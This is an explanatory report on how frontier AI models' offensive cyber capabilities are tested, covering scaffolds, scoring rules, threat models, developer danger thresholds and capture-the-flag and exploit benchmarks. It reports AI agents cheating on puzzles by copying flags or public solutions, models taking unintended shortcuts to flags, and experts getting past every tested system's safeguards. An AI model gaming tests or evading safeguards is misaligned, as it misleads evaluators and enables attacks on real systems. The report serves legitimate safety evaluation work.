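# Evaluating the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier AI models

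## What a cyber capability test measures and how one is built

Evaluations of offensive cyber capability measure how well an AI model can find security flaws in computer systems, exploit them and carry an attack through to its goal. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. Developers test their own models, usually around a release. Governments also test them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private firms and university groups build further tests. Developers use the results to judge whether a model needs stronger protection against misuse. A high score is not necessarily bad, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers to find flaws and fix them.

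The tests have changed as the models improved. Irregular, a security company whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic use, describes this history in its post *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Early tests used multiple-choice questions. Later ones used puzzles from hacking competitions, then tasks that isolate a single skill, such as getting a target machine to run the attacker's code. The newest are scenarios in which a model has to chain many such tasks together, as a real operation requires.

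### The stages of an attack

An intruder usually starts with reconnaissance, which means learning what machines and services an organisation exposes to the internet, what software runs on them and who works there. The next step is first access, which means getting into one machine. The intruder may trick an employee into handing over a password, or may use a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Using a vulnerability requires an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw to do something, such as run commands.

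The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds the data or controls they want. They search it for passwords and other useful information, try to gain wider permissions, and move to other machines until they find what they came for. They also try to stay hidden throughout, because many organisations run software that monitors for this kind of behaviour.

Documented vulnerabilities are already public, usually with a catalogue number and a fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that finding a zero-day can take an expert months. A model that shortened the search would remove one of the barriers that have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

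Security specialists have more formal versions of this sequence. The best known, the defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel for directing the captured machine) and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base, catalogues in much finer detail the techniques that real attackers have used. Testers use such schemes mainly to see which stages a test leaves out. When Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared existing AI tests with the chain, they found plenty of coverage of exploitation but little of reconnaissance, evasion or keeping access once inside.

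The length of an attack is a separate source of difficulty. Real attacks take dozens of linked steps across many machines and occupy human experts for hours, days or weeks, according to AISI remarks in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI first tried to reproduce this with a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

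Finding a vulnerability is far from enough to carry out an attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a set of tests on real phones, databases and other systems, lists reasons a genuine flaw may be useless to an attacker. The faulty code may not run in the configuration that people actually use, the attacker's input may never reach it, or the attacker may be unable to combine the flaw with anything else to reach a worthwhile goal.

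### The parts of a test

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it has to work as an agent that acts, receives the result and acts again. Software called a scaffold makes this possible by supplying the model with tools, memory and instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a simple scaffold used to test Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The scaffold gave the model a goal, some details of the environment and directions for using a command line. The model replied with a command, the scaffold ran it and returned the output, and the model chose its next command. The attempt ended when a hidden piece of text turned up or the model had used its 30 commands.

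That hidden text is called a flag, and a puzzle that the player solves by recovering it is a capture-the-flag task. AISI researcher Ghanem (2025) explains the appeal of these tasks in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The flag sits on a vulnerable server, the player has to exploit the vulnerability to read it, and a computer can grade the answer by checking whether it matches the flag.

Irregular divides a test into an environment, an objective and a configuration, a scheme that fits most tests in the field. The environment is the system under attack, which may be a single small server, a cyber range (a simulated network of several machines) or an actual phone in a rack. The objective is the outcome that counts as success, such as reading a protected file or reaching a closed-off part of the network. Designers often leave a route to the objective open on purpose, so they know that a solution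 exists and roughly how hard it is. Most of Irregular's tests have no planted route, so the company has to estimate the difficulty beforehand and correct the estimate after seeing how models perform.

The configuration covers everything the model has at the outset: its starting position, tools, passwords, information and limits. These details can change a score substantially. In *AgentCyberRange*, a set of tests from Fudan University, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied how much they told the model about the same targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications when it had only the target's address, and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints. On tasks that begin from an entry point and require spreading through an internal network, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

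The starting position also determines which stages of an attack the test covers. The ranges Ghanem described in early 2025 assumed the attacker already had initial access. Success on such a range is evidence that a model can move through a network, but it doesn't show whether the model could have broken in.

The scaffold also affects a model's score. AISI reports that its staff spent two weeks improving one for a leading model, rewriting its instructions and extending its tools, and the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing effort that an unoptimised one needed. Testers call this work elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A low score may result more from weak elicitation than from a lack of ability in the model.

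Tests also limit computing effort, usually with a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use in one attempt. The cap hardly mattered for older models, because they got stuck early and gained little from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that this had changed with the models of late 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails at 2 million tokens might therefore succeed at 50 million, so a published score is hard to interpret without its budget.

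### What counts as solved

The last part of a test is the scoring rule. Pass or fail on a single flag is easy to grade but doesn't show how close a model came. Many testers therefore add checkpoints or have experts read the record of the attempt. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

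Whether 3 out of 10 means "solved" depends on the rule. One common rule counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses it, with between 10 and 200 attempts at each task. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all *N* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so it succeeds at least once with probability

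1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a model succeeds in only 2% of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, in 10 attempts and 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, in 200 attempts. The task will therefore probably count as unsolved in a test that allows 10 attempts and almost certainly count as solved in one that allows 200, even though the model is the same.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | In 75 attempts | In 200 attempts |
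|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 31% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 78% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In its trends report, AISI repeats each task 10 times by default. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts per task, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. The extra attempts made the test easier for the older models, but Gemini 3 Pro had better tools and could take more steps per attempt. Google accepts that its scores are not strictly comparable between generations.

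The at-least-once rule suits threats such as someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, who can fail 49 times at no cost beyond the computing bill. AISI and Irregular measure this expense as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At AISI's average of around $10 a run, a task with a 2% success rate would cost about $500 per success, which is cheap for a valuable exploit. The success rate per attempt matters more for an intruder inside a monitored network, where one clumsy failure may alert the defenders and end the operation. By that standard, the strongest result so far is from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

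Failures also need careful interpretation. If a model fails a task 75 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so it might succeed within a few dozen more tries.

### Capability, deployed behaviour, uplift and harm

Estimating danger from a test score requires several separate quantities, each of which needs its own evidence, but public discussion tends to treat the score itself as a measure of danger.

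Most of the tests in the following sections aim to measure capability, meaning what the model can do when nothing holds it back. Testers often switch off the refusal training, filters and monitoring that serve as safeguards against harmful use of a released model. AISI did so for Zero Energy and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

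Other tests measure what the released product will do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore become more capable and harder to misuse at the same time, but the two don't always go together. In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI's experts also found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards. This is a good reason to keep measuring capability with safeguards off, since a determined attacker may be able to use nearly all of it.

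Uplift is how much a model helps a human attacker by lowering the cost of an attack or the skill it takes. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people do things they couldn't do before, from throughput uplift, which speeds up and scales up what they can already do. The direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to one group of people but not another and compare their results. AISI did this in biology and found that the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. Most cyber tests involve no human. They fit what *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the autonomy scenario, in which the AI carries out the attack itself, rather than the uplift scenario, in which it works alongside a person. A model's score when working alone can understate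 uplift, because a model that fails at the final step may still greatly help someone who can do that step. It can also overstate uplift, because a model that completes a routine task adds little for an expert who could have done it in ten minutes.

Test scores are even further from measuring harm, which depends on who wants to attack, what they already have, how fast defenders fix their systems and how much damage a successful intrusion does. Google defines its capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards, by uplift and expected harm instead of a test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an argument from people who thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated. They argue that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is fair evidence against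 the idea that a certain score brings disaster within weeks, but weak evidence about what either model can do, since safeguards, quick repairs or slow-moving criminals could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

Even capability alone was hard to judge in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in one of Google's test sets but none of the 13 in a newer, more realistic set. Much of this changed during 2026, as other models began to complete simulated attacks from start to finish.

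## Threat models, expert cost estimates and danger thresholds

Google had to decide from Gemini 3 Pro's two very different scores whether the model was dangerous, and there is no formula for doing that. Developers instead compare test results with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, which steps they must complete and where an AI model would help them. Much of a threat model comes from the judgement of security experts, so that judgement is part of the evidence for the decision and needs as much scrutiny as a test score.

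*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers build threat models. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers typically start with the worst outcomes, often drawn from past attacks such as NotPetya in 2017. They state their assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and resources, and about which weaknesses are in scope. They then look for the steps in the attack that stop most attackers, because help from an AI model matters most there, and choose tests that measure that help. The Forum advises developers to keep revising the threat model, since attackers keep trying new uses of AI.

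### From recorded attacks to cost estimates

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is a detailed example. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues mainly argue that AI could make the most expensive stages of an attack cheap enough for more groups to afford.

The first of the framework's four stages is to assemble a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many were modest, such as researching a documented vulnerability, making a fraudulent business email more persuasive or getting help with a script. The total is little evidence of how many attacks succeeded because of AI. The team also drew on a public database of major incidents and on breach records from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns.

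From this material they chose seven typical attack chains, judging each by how common it is, how much damage it does and how much AI might help:

- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
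- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Pricing the same attacks again with each new model should show whether AI is making them cheaper. Because the team favoured attacks that AI might help with, the set is better suited to early warning than to estimating how much AI cuts the cost of attacks in general.

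The second stage is to find the bottlenecks, the phases that take most of an attacker's resources. The team used Mandiant's records for a first list and then checked it with a survey. They selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage program, the WannaCry ransomware and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten offensive security experts from Google each took two cases. For each phase of an attack, they estimated the days of work and direct spending that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges, rated their own confidence and also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need. Seven cases had two estimators, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. In the other six, a second expert commented on the estimate.

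Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into dollar costs using a salary of $500,000. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for an attack.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
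| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Weaponization took the largest share by far. Reconnaissance came second, although few AI tests covered it at the time. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without that case, the average falls to $16,500.

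In the third stage, testers build or choose tasks that measure how far a model can relieve each bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest recording how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much the user still has to know and how easily the model can repeat the job on other targets. The fourth stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", meant to measure how much the model could change the economics of attacks. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and published success rates by skill and a chart of likely savings, but no total in dollars. They concluded that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale.

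### An invented example of the cost reasoning

Google used the same approach in its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro. One or two experts estimated the cost of each phase of a past attack, and Google then estimated what proportion of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. If phase *i* costs *c*ᵢ and AI automates a fraction *a*ᵢ of it, the attack costs

Σ *c*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *m*,

where *m* is the cost of running the model. The formula is a simple way to write the reasoning down, and all the figures below are invented.

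| Phase | Cost without AI | Fraction automated | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $80,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Weaponization | $200,000 | 60% | $80,000 |
| Delivery | $20,000 | 0% | $20,000 |
| Exploitation | $30,000 | 0% | $30,000 |
| Installation | $10,000 | 90% | $1,000 |
| Command and control | $20,000 | 0% | $20,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $40,000 | 0% | $40,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | | $231,000 |

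If the model costs $9,000 to run, the attack now costs $240,000, a saving of 40%. The model performs best at installation, but that saves only $9,000, whereas its help with weaponization saves $120,000 even though it performs worse there. A test score that weighted both phases equally would not reflect this difference in savings.

Estimating harm from cost savings also requires an estimate of how many groups can afford an attack at each price. Suppose a model cuts the cost of an attack from $400,000 to $240,000. If ten criminal groups can afford the higher price and forty can afford the lower one, the number of groups able to afford the attack quadruples. If no additional groups can afford the lower price, the same 40% saving only makes the attack cheaper for the original ten. Testing the model can't show how many groups can afford each price.

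### How developers define their thresholds

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for cyber is Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold's definition contains no figure for uplift or harm.

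Google also sets an alert threshold to identify models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model passes this threshold, Google has to work out how close the model is to the level and prepare a response, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If the model is judged to be still far from the level and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold as part of its response.

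Experts review the test results and decide whether the model has reached the level itself. They allow a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and threat models. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly.

Google can still release a model that reaches the level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. In making that judgment, it may consider rival products, since releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can justify its own release by pointing to the others.

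OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which reproduces its members' definitions as of January 2026, a model rated High removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

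- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

A model could meet the first condition without breaking into a network. The second requires a complete attack but doesn't mention zero-days, so a model might meet it by combining stolen passwords and configuration mistakes in a new way.

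OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. Its summary of the decision matches the first condition, and its examples include expert tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Whether that amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI based its judgement on the evidence as a whole.

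The Forum lists a capability threshold for Anthropic that covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Examples include discovering new chains of zero-day exploits and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. However, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a survey of company testing by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reported that Anthropic's policy tracked cyber risk without a formal threshold. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic watches for this ability but has not fixed in advance which safeguards it would trigger. More would then depend on what the company decides when a model gains it.

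The Frontier Model Forum finds two recurring ideas among its members: AI that significantly helps people with little expertise, and AI that carries out whole attacks alone. The members have not agreed on what "significant" help means, or on what counts as the "state of the art" security that a hardened target should have. A model that OpenAI rates Critical could therefore be no more capable than one that Google places below its own threshold.

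### The verdicts on Gemini

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but Google concluded that neither had reached the level. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded an earlier verdict that neither this level nor a separate Cyber Autonomy Level 1 had been reached. Google's current framework has only the uplift level.

Google reached the same verdict on Gemini 3 Pro that November. The model passed the alert threshold by solving nearly all the hard tasks in the older set, but Google judged it below the level because it completed none of the newer simulated attacks. These results are consistent because the older tasks mostly test separate skills, while the newer ones test whether the model can combine them. A high score on the older tasks is therefore a warning that a more dangerous ability may be close.

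One weakness in this verdict is that Google's cost reasoning treats partial automation as a benefit to attackers, but a score for complete attacks doesn't measure that benefit. In the invented example above, the AI completes no phase by itself and still cuts the cost by 40%. Gemini 3 Pro's failures are good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much money it would save a competent attacker. Outside testers found that it did some well-defined jobs faster than people but still struggled with hard ones, which supports Google's verdict but doesn't measure the savings.

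Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the level. Testers found that its Deep Think mode was no more capable, and that it did considerably worse once they accounted for computing costs. The card gives no cyber scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the level the model was.

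According to the card, as long as a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the level. Google lost this "safety buffer" for cyber when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold, so it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro extra testing.

Google did a new assessment for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) covers cyber threat models, elicitation, an assessment against the capability level and independent outside testing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa (2026), who also helped create the 2025 cost framework, describes the company's approach to the release. Two weeks later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced that model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. The February finding that Gemini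 3.1 Pro had not reached the capability level does not apply to either Gemini 4 model.

### How far to trust the judgements

The cost figures come from ten people at one company, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that such estimates are subjective. If the assumed salary is wrong, all the labour costs rise or fall together, so the ranking of phases hardly changes. Weaponization has nearly twice the share of any other phase and would probably stay first even if the experts' estimates were fairly inaccurate. The dollar averages are much less reliable, as the effect of SolarWinds shows.

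Using a Google expert as the yardstick is a bigger problem. A phase that takes this expert two days may be impossible for a beginner at any price. If a model guided the beginner through it, this measure would count only two days' pay saved, even though the model had created a new attacker. The survey covered what a sophisticated attacker would need but included no estimates for beginners. Company thresholds have roughly the opposite gap. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

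Better measurements could replace some of the guesswork. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Slater's company, which offers continuous AI red teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), considered public cyber benchmarks "useless" by late 2025. Slater wants new ones that measure how much effort or money a model needs for a long, sophisticated attack. Developers could compare those figures with the experts' estimates for the same attack without AI.

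Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. The 13 attacks in the survey took place between 2010 and 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. Inflation statistics have a similar problem, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheap, and a fixed basket misses the change. Attackers might likewise turn to operations that were once unprofitable, such as thousands of individually tailored intrusions into small businesses. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and intend to update the basket accordingly, but an update based on recorded attacks can come only after someone has noticed the new kind of attack. Their misuse data also draws on how known groups used Gemini, so it can miss people who used other models or whom Google did not detect.

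Developers have a conflict of interest because they decide whether a model is dangerous and also want to sell it. A finding that the model has reached a danger threshold brings delay and expense. Google responds that it builds in a safety margin and uses outside groups that choose their own methods, but Google still interprets those groups' findings and makes the decision. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is better evidence that a developer can rule against its own commercial interest, although a Critical rating also advertises a very capable product.

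Developers also write the rules and can change them. Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the capability level, but later analysis did. Gemini 3 Pro did better on one set of biology questions but fell below even the alert threshold, because Google had revised its method by then. Google DeepMind (2025) defended the revision as a way to identify the threats that need the strictest controls, and Google says the new method is closer to real-world harm. The alert for cyber remained in effect under both versions.

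## Capture-the-flag tasks and documented vulnerabilities

Gemini 3 Pro passed Google's cyber alert threshold on capture-the-flag tasks, the most common short test of cyber capability. In the other common short test, the model tries to reproduce or exploit a documented vulnerability. Both kinds of test are easy to repeat and mostly easy to grade. By late 2026, the best models had come close to full marks on many of them, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

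### Google's first challenge set

Google developed its "key skills" set with an outside company. It has 50 challenges in four areas, which Google chose by studying what real attacks require:

- reconnaissance
- tool development, meaning writing software for security work
- tool usage, meaning doing routine jobs with common and specialist tools
- operational security, meaning staying hidden during and after an operation

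Each challenge isolates one task that can delay an attack, such as writing an exploit for a documented vulnerability. Google rates 12 of the 50 challenges as hard, meaning they require the skill of an experienced security professional.

The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of these 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools, including web search, which may account for some of the improvement.

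In two of the 11 challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut. Experts who read the records of those attempts for Google concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both as intended, so they counted both. Excluding them would have lowered the score to 9 out of 12, still well above the earlier models' scores. Counting them made sense because the test was meant to give early warning, and in such a test missing a dangerous ability is worse than raising a false alarm.

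### Other capture-the-flag sets

AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The tasks cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert and uses these estimates to calculate time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can handle.

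In 2023 the best models could do apprentice tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. Expert tasks typically need ten or more years of experience, and no model completed one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Models had five attempts at each advanced task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

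Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's next set of results. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points separating it from GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two means little. Their lead of at least 16 points over the other two models is large enough to take seriously.

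Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 similarly narrow tasks in three domains. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compare Astra with its predecessor:

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, average success | GPT-6 Astra, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Since it succeeded every time in the first two domains, the two tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. Its 52% average on evasion includes those two zeros, so its average on the other evasion tasks must be higher. Even so, evasion hardly improved between the two models, while other results improved much more, such as those from Irregular's tests on real products. This suggests that models can get better at finding and exploiting flaws without getting much better at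 avoiding detection, although the evasion domain has too few tasks to be sure.

Scores on capture-the-flag tasks can rise quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI drew the challenges from school, university and professional competitions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to keep working on one job after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. This may have helped with long puzzles, but we can't tell how much from the two scores.

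By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both this set and CVE-Bench, a public test of 40 documented vulnerabilities in web applications. The best AI agents had originally scored about 13% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both tests as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

Even before models saturated the set, OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that capture-the-flag tasks have attack paths scripted in advance and test technical skills in isolation. They don't test whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive people, blend in with normal activity or adapt to a defender.

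### Cybench and the problem of public answers

Many earlier tests reused puzzles from public competitions. The best known is Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Cybench breaks tasks into subtasks so that testers can measure partial progress. Another collection, NYU CTF Bench, has 200 puzzles from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used such collections to evaluate their models.

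Players often publish their solutions after a competition. A model may have read these in training, which researchers call contamination, or may look them up during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) measured the effect by entering AI agents in five live competitions, whose puzzles had no public solutions yet. The agents used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. They solved 14.4% of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the live ones.

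The live puzzles may have been harder, so this gap doesn't prove contamination. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the puzzles the same but told an agent to rely on its own reasoning and not on anything it already knew about the particular challenge. Its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, averaged over two models. This is better evidence of recall, but the instruction could have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge, and the difference is only 14 solves out of 360.

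The evidence that agents look up answers is much more direct. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its records contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag from a public source and 8 by following someone else's written solution. Human players search the web too, so banning search would make the test less realistic. Lee and colleagues recommend using fresh puzzles instead.

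Private sets such as Google's and AISI's are less exposed to this problem because their solutions are not in public collections, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the tests.

### Turning real flaws into tasks

Competition puzzles are usually small programs with flaws that someone put there on purpose. Documented vulnerabilities let testers use large, widely used software with flaws that its programmers made by accident. The designers of a test rebuild the software as it was before the fix, confirm that the flaw is present and package everything so that it behaves the same way on every run. They then decide how much of the public record to give the model and what result to demand. Three well-known tests made different choices:

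| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in 188 software projects | 898 in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel | 41 in a browser engine |
| Main information given | Description and source code | Description, source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Description, source code and the fix |
| Result demanded | An input that reproduces the flaw | Running code without permission | As many as possible of 16 steps, ending with running code |
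| Best result at launch | About 20% | 157 flaws (17%) | Running code through 18 flaws |

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether a model, given a written description of a flaw, can produce an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. The work also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete fixes.

Crashing a program is much easier than exploiting the flaw behind the crash. Automated tools can cause crashes just by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to use the malfunction to gain control over what the program does, usually despite defences designed to prevent this. A high CyberGym score therefore shows that a model can analyse and reproduce flaws, but is weak evidence that it can exploit them.

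### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, which is where CyberGym's tasks end, and the model must develop it into a working exploit. The tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each target holds a newly generated flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

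An attempt succeeds only if the model reads the flag by using the intended flaw. Old software often has other flaws, so a second AI agent checks the record of the attempt to see which one the model used. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used it for 120. Models sometimes noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes decided that the given one was hopeless and searched for another. Either flaw would serve an attacker, so the stricter score understates what the models could do to these particular programs. To check the judging, two researchers labelled 58 of the attempts by hand. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

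Most of the exploits worked only when standard defences, such as placing data at unpredictable locations in memory, were switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by the older Opus 4.6, because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. When the researchers let Mythos Preview run for six hours instead of the standard two, it was still solving new tasks after the first two hours. The researchers had arranged access to the models without the usual filters. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

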